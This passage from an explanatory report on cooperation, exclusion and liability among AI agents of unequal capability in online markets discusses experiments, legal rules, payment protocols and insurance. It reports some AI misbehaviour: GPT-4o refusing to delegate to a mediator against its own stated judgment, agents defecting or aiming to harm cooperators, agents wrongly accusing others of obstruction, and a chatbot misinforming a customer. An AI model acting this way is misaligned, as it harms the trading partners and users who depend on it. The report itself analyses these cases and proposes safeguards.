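| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.06 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The two mechanisms with the highest averages also had by far the largest gaps between Gemini and GPT-4o. GPT-4o did better with every mechanism than with none, but it did best with repetition, the simplest. It often declined to delegate to the mediator in order to "stay unpredictable", even when its notes identified delegating as the best move. Qwen3-30B, the cheapest model, also delegated inconsistently. A platform that adopts mediation should therefore probably make delegation the default for weak agents.

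A strong model can also lose out. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes "overly nice", scored only 0.56 with contracts. Its score rose to 0.80 in the simulated market, as the models that occasionally defected lost users.

Cooperation averaged 0.59 when models played the same partner repeatedly, but 0.32 or less when partners changed every round and models could see their reputations. Models defected 80–100% of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. A good reputation brought little benefit, because models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record.

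A short record also doesn't show whether an agent defected to cheat or to punish a cheat, so an agent that punishes cheats may damage its own reputation. The fuller record was supposed to show the difference, but the models did worse with it. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* suggests that the extra information became clutter, and that agents might do better if they could first agree on how to interpret a record. It also warns that each score applies to only one version of a mechanism, so a better reputation system might change the ranking.

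The nearly perfect scores in the last column arose partly because users stopped choosing the models that cooperated badly, which in practice is a form of exclusion. Tewolde says it is still an open question whether these mechanisms can sustain cooperation among stronger agents without exposing weaker ones to exploitation.

Unlike CoopEval, *Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) let agents punish a chosen target by spending 0.3 units to take 1 unit from it. Three cooperators and three free-riders played for 20 rounds. Each side followed its own written list of rules, which a language model revised over 30 generations to raise that side's score. The cooperators' score rose from 0.37 to 0.78 and the free-riders' from 0.18 to 0.78, as the free-riders learned to contribute enough to avoid punishment. Scores converged on about the same level when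 the pot grew by a factor of 1.2, 2 or 3 instead of 1.5.

Kumar and colleagues did not run the game without punishment, so some of the improvement may have come from better rules. Their score also combines several things and isn't a contribution rate. But the result is consistent with Fehr and Gächter's, whose game set a similar price for punishment.

Punishment failed completely when the free-riders' only goal was to lower the cooperators' score, and the cooperators averaged about 0.20. Fines can deter agents that want to profit, but these agents don't mind losing money. They also started with rules to punish only cooperators, so punishment harmed the group it was meant to protect. A group therefore has to exclude such agents rather than rely on fining them.

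### Avoiding weak agents

Excluding an agent takes less effort than punishing it, since the excluder only has to work with another agent instead. Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, studied whom language models choose to work with. Agents had to answer questions or debate, and each held only part of the evidence. One agent sent another a message, and the recipient decided how many tokens, how many extra rounds and how much reasoning to devote to the connection. The network began with four agents and developed over 100 steps.

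When the two kinds of agent differed only in their model, the agents with the stronger model generally became more influential. This happened with GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, with Gemini-3.5-Flash and the older Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, and with a large and a small Llama. The size of the effect varied with the task.

The roles assigned to agents could reverse the pattern. Agents told to explain an answer became more central than those told to verify one, and agents arguing for a claim became more central than those arguing against it. This remained true when the explainers ran on the weaker Gemini model and the verifiers on the stronger one, which left the agents best able to catch a mistake on the edge of the network.

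Over five rounds of communication, correct answers spread when reliable agents were central, and false claims spread when unreliable ones were. Zhang and Krishnamurthy then weakened the links from explainers to verifiers, which modestly improved the answers where the explainers were the less reliable agents and made them worse where the central agents were the reliable ones.

Part of the pattern comes from the experiment's design. The software offered the more prominent kind of agent as a contact more often, so early popularity led to more popularity regardless of what the agents preferred. The messages were also meant to persuade the recipient to connect, so agents may have chosen partners that sounded convincing, which would explain why explainers did so well.

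Avoiding a weak agent is prudent when its failures would cost more than its successes bring in. Suppose a deal earns the strong agent's principal $8 if it works and loses $40 if it fails. The deal is worth making only if the chance of failure is below 1 in 6. A partner that fails 10% of the time brings in $3.20 per deal on average, while one that fails 30% of the time loses $6.40.

But if half the weak agents are of each kind and the strong agent can't tell them apart, it would lose an average of $1.60 per deal and does best to avoid them all. This shuts out the better half, who are willing to cooperate and good enough to be worth dealing with, and they can't build a record to prove it because nobody deals with them. If the strong agent expects 20 deals with each good partner, a test that reveals which is which would be worth up to $32 per agent tested. Small trial orders could also reveal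 the good agents, much as BitTorrent lets newcomers prove themselves by choosing some partners at random.

An agent can also judge others by the model they run on. Copies of the same model have much more in common than people from the same town, so bad experiences with one copy are evidence about the next. But principals give their agents different tools and instructions, and a weak model with a good checking program may be a safer partner than a strong model without one. Excluding every copy of a model because some failed would punish the principals who had taken the most care.

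### Wrong verdicts, abuse and appeals

A strong agent that acts as private police judges disputes to which it is a party. Its principal may gain from a guilty verdict. A bakery, for example, could use one to refuse payment for flour that arrived late, or to drive a competing bakery's agent off the platform. Even an honest agent may judge badly, as the agents in Anthropic's server experiment did when they mistook one another's work for deliberate obstruction.

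Human punishers are not reliable either. Benedikt Herrmann and colleagues ran public goods games with punishment in 16 places around the world and reported in 2008 that people in some of them punished high contributors about as much as free-riders. If victims can strike back, even justified punishment may start a feud. A weak agent usually can't strike back at a strong one, which prevents the feud but also removes a check on unfair punishment. Some agents behave badly when nobody can stop them, as the kings in Borah's experiment did.

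One safeguard is to require more than one agent for any damaging action. Kumar and colleagues tried this in a second game, in which two sides gathered resources on a grid and could attack each other. Each attack normally had a 25% chance of success. When the chance was changed to 5% for a lone attack and 60% for a joint one, the attackers' average deficit against a cooperative side grew from 0.27 to 0.66. A platform could similarly let any agent report cheating but act only after a second agent has confirmed it from the records. The second agent should run on a different model, to reduce the risk that both make the same mistake.

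A platform can also do better than private police because it sees everyone's deals. Suppose ten buyers each drop a cheat after losing three deliveries to it, worth $40 each. With separate records, they lose $1,200 before the last of them drops it, compared with $120 if they share a record and all drop it after three losses in total.

Sharing makes a careless rule more dangerous, though. An honest agent that botches 10% of its deliveries will eventually miss three, so a rule that excludes sellers after three misses would shut it out of the whole market. It is better to judge sellers by their failure rate. If the platform excludes sellers that miss six or more of 20 deliveries, it will wrongly exclude about 1% of the honest weak agents described earlier and catch 98% of the cheats that skip half their deliveries. A cheat that knows the rule can skip five in every 20 and stay, so the platform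 will still need to investigate suspicious cases or charge sellers for each missed delivery.

The platform can publish its rules in advance, tell an excluded agent's principal what went wrong and listen to the principal's response. Agents may accept rules that they helped to choose. In most of the CoopEval games with mediators or contracts, at least one proposal won every player's approval 70–90% of the time. But a platform that earns commission has a reason to be lenient with its largest sellers, and if it runs its own agents, it competes with those it polices. Its mistakes also do more harm than a single buyer's, because a seller can replace one buyer but may have no one left to sell to if the main platform bans it.

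A public body has less reason to favour particular sellers, and it can police the platform too. But it is slow, and a bakery that needs flour tomorrow can't wait for a hearing, so the work is best divided. A strong agent should be free to refuse a deal that looks bad and to report what it has seen, including early warnings about cheating. The platform can briefly suspend an agent on good evidence. Long bans should be open to appeal before somebody who doesn't trade on the platform, and the courts should decide whether one side must compensate the other.

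The strong agent's principal still pays for the checks behind its reports, and the other buyers benefit. A platform could cover that cost with a small fee on every deal, as in pooled punishment. The platform should pay for evidence that turns out to be correct, whichever side it supports. If it paid for each conviction instead, strong agents would have a reason to accuse weak agents of defection when the weak agents had only failed.

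## Who pays under liability rules, contracts and insurance

If an order goes wrong despite all the checking, somebody has to bear the loss, and it need not be the party that should have prevented it. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi treated preventing losses and bearing them as separate problems. He argued that the law should generally charge the *cheapest cost avoider*, whoever can prevent the loss at the lowest cost, to keep the total cost of accidents and precautions low. To limit the hardship from accidents that still happen, he argued, it should spread their cost among many people or charge someone who can afford it.

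### One wrong order under different rules

Suppose a bakery's weak agent has a 4% chance of ordering far too much butter. The surplus would fill a cold store the bakery shares with a café and spoil $1,000 worth of the café's food. The expected loss is $40 per order. The bakery could prevent it by paying someone $30 to review the order. The wholesaler's stronger agent could prevent it with a $5 check against the bakery's past orders.

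Under *strict liability*, a party pays for the damage whether or not it was careless. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Economists usually consider a precaution reasonable if it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. Under *shared fault*, a court divides the loss between careless parties. The table shows what happens if each side minimises its own costs without bargaining with the other.

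| Rule | Precaution | Expected cost per order | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | None | $40 | Café |
| Strict liability for the bakery | Review | $30 | Bakery |
| Strict liability for the wholesaler | Check | $5 | Wholesaler |
| Negligence | Check | $5 | Wholesaler |
| Shared fault, half each | Check | $5 | Wholesaler |

The review and the check both cost less than $40, so skipping either could count as negligence, but only one of them is needed. The table's figures apply if the court expects the cheaper one. If the court instead expected buyers to review their own orders, the bakery would spend $30.

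With shared fault, the wholesaler checks if it expects to pay more than 12.5% of the loss, because 12.5% of $40 is $5, while the bakery reviews only if it expects to pay more than 75%. Having to pay a little over $125 per mistake is therefore enough to make the wholesaler check. An insurer or a public fund could pay the café the remaining $875 or so, and the wholesaler would still check.

If bargaining is easy, it matters less whom the law holds liable. A strictly liable bakery could pay the wholesaler $10 for the check, and both would gain. Agents may make such bargains easier, but a weak agent may not recognize that it needs one.

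The strong side can often prevent the mistake more cheaply, because its agent reads the order anyway and can spot mistakes that the weak agent can't. But it has to know which buyers have weak agents. If only one order in ten comes from a weak agent and strong agents never make this mistake, checking every order costs $50 for each order from a weak agent, which is more than the loss it prevents. Checking every order is cheaper than the review only if weak agents place more than one order in six. The wholesaler also may not know that the bakery really does need extra butter for a wedding. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff proposed charging whichever party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison.

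### Why the weak side should pay something

Now suppose the check misses one wrong order in ten, which leaves an expected loss of $4 per order. The wholesaler pays it under strict liability, but the café bears it under negligence because the wholesaler did everything the court expected.

If the wholesaler always pays, the bakery has no reason to care how often its agent is wrong. It might save 60 cents an order by switching to a model that gets 20% of orders wrong. The expected loss from errors the check misses would then rise from $4 to $20, and the wholesaler would bear all of it. This is the same moral hazard that subsidies can cause.

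Charging the bakery $5 for every wrong order the wholesaler catches can stop it from switching to the worse model. The worse model would then cost the bakery 72 cents more in fees per order, so switching would no longer save it money. The fee can be this low because the wholesaler catches many more mistakes than it misses.

Another weakness of negligence, which the economist Steven Shavell analysed in 1980, is that it makes people careful but doesn't limit how often they do something risky. Once the wholesaler's check satisfies the court, neither trading partner pays for the remaining $4, so they may automate orders even when the saving is smaller than the expected damage to the café.

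### When the party at fault can't pay

A bakery with only $500 can't lose $1,000. If it is strictly liable, its expected loss is 4% of $500, or $20, so it won't spend $30 on a review. The review is worthwhile only if the bakery has at least $750 at stake. Shavell studied this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), named after the legal term for people too poor to be worth suing.

A negligence rule gives the bakery a slightly stronger incentive to review its orders than strict liability does. Suppose the review lowers the chance of a mistake from 4% to 0.5%, and the bakery has only $800 to pay damages with. Under strict liability, reviewing saves it 3.5% of $800, or $28, which is less than the review costs. Under negligence, a bakery that reviews its orders owes nothing even if one goes wrong, so reviewing saves it 4% of $800, or $32, which is more than the review costs.

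Shavell also showed that people who can't pay in full have too little reason to buy insurance. Full cover for the café's loss would cost at least $40 per order, but without insurance the bakery with $500 would expect to lose only $20. A law could require the bakery to buy insurance or leave a deposit. A deposit of $1,000 would cover the whole loss and give the bakery a reason to review its orders. A neutral party should hold the money, since a wholesaler that held it could keep it unfairly.

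Another solution is to let the victim collect full damages from whichever party can pay, which will often be the strong agent's principal. This also gives that principal a reason to avoid trading partners with little money, even careful ones.

AI agents could make the problem worse, because a developer or user can run them through a company with almost no assets. Making an agent itself legally responsible would have the same effect unless somebody gave it money to pay claims.

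### Finding out which agent caused the loss

When fault is shared, someone has to work out what each agent did. Finding the cause of a failure in the job's records is called *failure attribution*. An early benchmark, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), collected failure logs from 127 systems of language-model agents. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2%.

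Newer methods do much better. *ASCon* (2026) reports the highest of these results, 81.58% for the agent and 63.90% for the step, but its tests mainly used a different set of cases, so some of the gain may come from easier logs. *StepFinder* (2026) beat the best method based on a language model by 9.52% on automatically generated systems. On the harder set, it beat a method of this kind by more than 200%, though from a low starting point.

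Naming the agent at fault is easier than naming the faulty step because one agent may act many times. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains, a prediction can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. Some benchmarks also accept errors that a court could not. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) includes a measure that accepts answers within a fixed number of steps of the right one, but when two companies' agents take turns, an answer that is one step off names the wrong company.

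These accuracy levels can change behaviour. Suppose a court charges whichever of the two agents a tool blames, and the weak agent made the mistake. At 53.5% accuracy, the bakery expects to pay $21.40 per order and won't spend $30 on a review. At 81.58%, it expects to pay $32.63, which makes the review worthwhile. The wholesaler is wrongly blamed in the remaining cases, so it expects to pay $7.37 and still has a reason to make its $5 check.

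A more accurate tool could make prevention more expensive. Above 87.5% accuracy, the wholesaler expects to pay less than $5 and stops checking, which leaves the bakery to spend $30. This happens because these tools look for the earliest mistake that led to the failure, while a later agent might have been able to catch that mistake at the lowest cost. *StepFinder* gives extra weight to early errors, which could count against buyers because their agents usually move first. A court would also have to ask who could have stopped the mistake, and at what cost.

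The usual form of the task also allows only one culprit. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers would need to extend the task to cover failures with several interacting causes. The wrong butter order is such a failure, because it does damage only if one agent makes a mistake and the other doesn't stop it.

### European product liability

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and counts software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property and personal data.

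Suppose a householder's weak agent misreads a forecast and asks a heating company's stronger agent to turn off the boiler during a frost. The stronger agent complies without checking, and the pipes burst. If both agents are defective and helped to cause the damage, the householder can claim the full amount from either manufacturer. Neither manufacturer can limit its liability to the householder through its terms of service. The one that pays may then try to recover part of the amount from the other under national law.

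The directive also helps victims prove their claims. Once a victim has a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if this is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can rebut the presumption. These rules matter for agents because companies usually hold the logs.

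One provision protects small software companies by allowing a large manufacturer that builds their software into its product to agree not to reclaim compensation from them. The manufacturer then bears the whole loss, which may encourage it to test the software carefully.

However, the directive leaves out most of the losses in a market like the bakery's. Only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for purely financial losses or for property used only for work, so the directive wouldn't compensate the café for its food or the bakery for surplus flour. A weak agent also isn't defective just because a better one exists. It only has to provide the safety that people are entitled to expect, and an agent that makes mistakes in 4% of orders may do so.

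The new rules are due within days. They cover products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, a date that the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved by one day. Member states have until 9 December to pass national laws, but many are likely to be late. With fewer than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three countries that had finished, 12 with draft laws and 12 with no published draft. A directive generally doesn't bind private companies until a country puts it into national law, so victims in late countries may at first have to rely on older rules.

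A separate AI liability directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, might have closed some of the gaps. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October, while a leading centre-right member said the EU's existing AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

### American rules on blame and mistakes

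Under California's Civil Code section 1714.46, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't defend themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule, known as AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

The section removes one defense but doesn't make anyone strictly liable. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. According to a summary in the policy database AGORA, they can also present evidence that others were at fault. If their agents err together, the bakery and the wholesaler can therefore each blame the other company, but neither can argue in its defense that its own agent acted independently. Under California's general rules, if both companies were negligent, the café can usually collect its full economic loss from either, and the companies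 settle their shares between themselves.

The main US rules on mistaken contracts come from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has enacted. It lets individuals out of some mistaken contracts, but only if they made the mistake themselves while dealing with somebody else's agent. If the bakery's own agent orders 200 sacks instead of 20, that rule doesn't apply, and other rules decide who pays.

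One of them resembles Calabresi's test. The West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error*, an official version of the Act's error rule, applies when two parties have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors in their messages. If only one party follows the procedure, it can cancel the effect of any error that the other would have caught by following it too. The rule protects neither party if both skip the procedure. If the bakery and the wholesaler agree to confirm every order above 50 sacks and only the wholesaler fails to do so, the bakery may be able to cancel the order.

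Who pays then depends on the contract and the ordinary law of mistake. Under that law, a buyer generally has to honour its own mistaken order, so the bakery pays. But it may be able to cancel if the seller had reason to know of the mistake.

This exception could make a strong agent a legal burden. If the wholesaler's agent marked the order as a probable error and confirmed it anyway, its log would be excellent evidence for the bakery. A weaker sales agent might not have detected the error. The wholesaler therefore has an incentive not to check orders for errors, unless courts hold it responsible for what its agent could easily have detected.

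Courts have little experience deciding what a company knows through its software. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known, because the trading programs followed fixed rules. This approach would be hard to apply to a language model, since nobody programs its individual decisions.

### The Air Canada chatbot

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows how a court may treat a company's agent that gives a customer false information. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said customers could apply for them within 90 days of receiving a ticket, even after travelling, but it linked to a page that contradicted this.

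Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ruled that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care and that Moffatt had no reason to double-check one part of the site against another. The airline had to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

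Only one software agent made a mistake here, so the case doesn't settle who pays when two do. If Moffatt had sent an AI agent, Air Canada could have argued that the agent should have read the linked page, since doing so would have taken only a moment. A court might then have reduced the damages or rejected the claim. This argument would be stronger against the user of a strong agent than against the user of a weak one or a person acting without an agent. The decision also comes from a small-claims tribunal, so courts don't have to follow it.

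### What contracts settle first

Few of these disputes will reach a court, because contracts usually determine who bears a loss. Companies write many of these contracts to protect themselves. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the bank JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details would bear any resulting losses. Hong (2026) reports in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that the bank also blocks outside agents that try to log in with those details, though it supports data sharing that customers have authorised.

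New payment schemes are meant to record what an agent was allowed to do. In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a purchase leaves signed records called *mandates*. The user signs the exact basket if present, or otherwise signs limits in advance, such as 30 sacks at no more than $36 each, and the agent later signs a basket within them. The current version, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, requires the merchant to check the basket against those limits with ordinary code, even if the merchant uses a language model for everything else.

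This is close to the $5 check in the butter example. A bakery that signed a limit of 30 sacks would be protected from an order for 200, however weak its agent, but an order for 30 when it needed 20 would pass every check. If the agent exceeds the limit and the merchant's software fails to catch it, the records show both failures, and the bakery has a good case for a refund. But if the bakery itself approved the wrong basket, its signature is evidence against its claim.

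The protocol doesn't specify who pays. Version 0.1 included a guide to the evidence for common disputes but left liability to each payment network's contracts. Version 0.2 omits the details of dispute resolution and excludes cases where one shopping agent passes its authority to another. If a strong agent delegates a purchase to a weak one, the parties need another agreement on who is responsible for it.

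FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* (2026) reports that by April 2026 Visa's public rules contained express requirements for agents' purchases, including identity checks, while Mastercard's processing rules didn't mention agents. Visa's rules, as quoted in TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed*, make cardholders responsible for an agent's actions "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". The rules also require defined payment instructions, so a cardholder might still be able to dispute a purchase that broke those instructions. Neither card network's public dispute guides have a category for agents' mistakes.

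Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* describes records of the buyer's intent, including spending limits and the contents of the basket, that merchants can use in disputes. These records help establish what happened but don't settle who pays for a misunderstanding. *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, from the payment company Worldpay, explains that existing rules handle fraud fairly well, usually by charging the bank that issued the card, but don't clearly assign the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing.

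American Express has gone further by committing to cover erroneous purchases by registered agents, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*. This protects users of weak agents, but merchants or other cardholders may pay for it through higher fees. If American Express can track which agents make the most mistakes, it could limit the moral hazard by removing them from the register.

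When a customer wins a dispute, the merchant usually bears the loss, according to the dispute-management company Chargeflow. If the merchant can't pay, the company that processes its card payments has to, so processors may require merchants to keep money in reserve. These reserves work like deposits and protect buyers from a failing seller, but they don't protect the café, which isn't a party to the payment.

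### Insurance

An insurer can pay for a loss that would ruin a small business, but its cover creates moral hazard too. The insurer can limit this by leaving part of each loss with the customer or by making cover conditional on a precaution. In the butter example, it could require the $5 check and charge much less than $40 for the remaining risk.

Insurance still covers only some AI failures. Standard US liability policies mainly cover injury and property damage, so they probably wouldn't pay for surplus flour. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Some specialist policies do cover an AI system's mistakes, including one that Armilla, a Canadian company, launched with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. According to the Financial Times, that policy might pay if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. Such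 a policy would cover an agent that gets worse, but perhaps not a weak agent that has always been wrong 4% of the time.

Shared errors are a particular problem for insurers. Suppose 10,000 bakeries each face a 4% chance of a $1,000 loss. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects to pay $400,000, and the total will be between about $361,000 and $439,000 in 95% of cases. If all the bakeries use the same model and always fail together, the insurer has a 4% chance of paying $10 million. The expected payout is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve and will charge for it. Bakeries that use an uncommon model may be cheaper to insure, even if that model is slightly less reliable.

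### Losses that stay where they fall

Some outsiders have no one to claim compensation from. If a mistaken order empties the warehouse, other bakeries may lose a day's sales, but they have no contract with the buyer and no physical damage. The European directive excludes their loss, courts in many countries rarely allow negligence claims for purely financial harm, and a payment network has no reason to refund anyone outside the transaction.

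Other victims have valid claims that aren't worth pursuing. Moffatt waited about 15 months from the first refund request to the decision, and paid a C$125 fee that the tribunal made the airline reimburse. Hardly anyone would go through this over a few dollars. A company whose agent causes thousands of small losses may therefore pay less than one whose agent causes a single large loss, even if the small losses add up to more.

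Buyers with strong agents can also end up paying. If a wholesaler is liable for weak agents' mistakes but can't tell which agents are weak, it may add the cost of checking to everyone's price. Each bakery with a strong agent then pays up to $5 more per order for a risk it doesn't create.

Finally, the Haiku users in Project Deal got worse prices without noticing, so they wouldn't have known they had anything to claim. Signed mandates would make such a loss even harder to challenge, because the records would prove that the buyer had authorised any price within its limit. A regulator could expose these losses by requiring marketplaces to publish the average prices each model obtains for similar goods.
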